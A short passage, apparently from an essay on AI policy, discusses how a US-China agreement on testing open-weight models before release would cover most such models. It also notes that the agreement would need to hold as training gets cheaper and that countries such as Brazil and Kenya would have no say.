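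Nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from companies in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two governments on testing before release would cover most of them, though not those from Mistral in France. The agreement would have to keep working as training became cheaper and more countries could produce such models. People in countries such as Brazil and Kenya, who can download the same weights and suffer from the same misuse, would still have no part in the decision.
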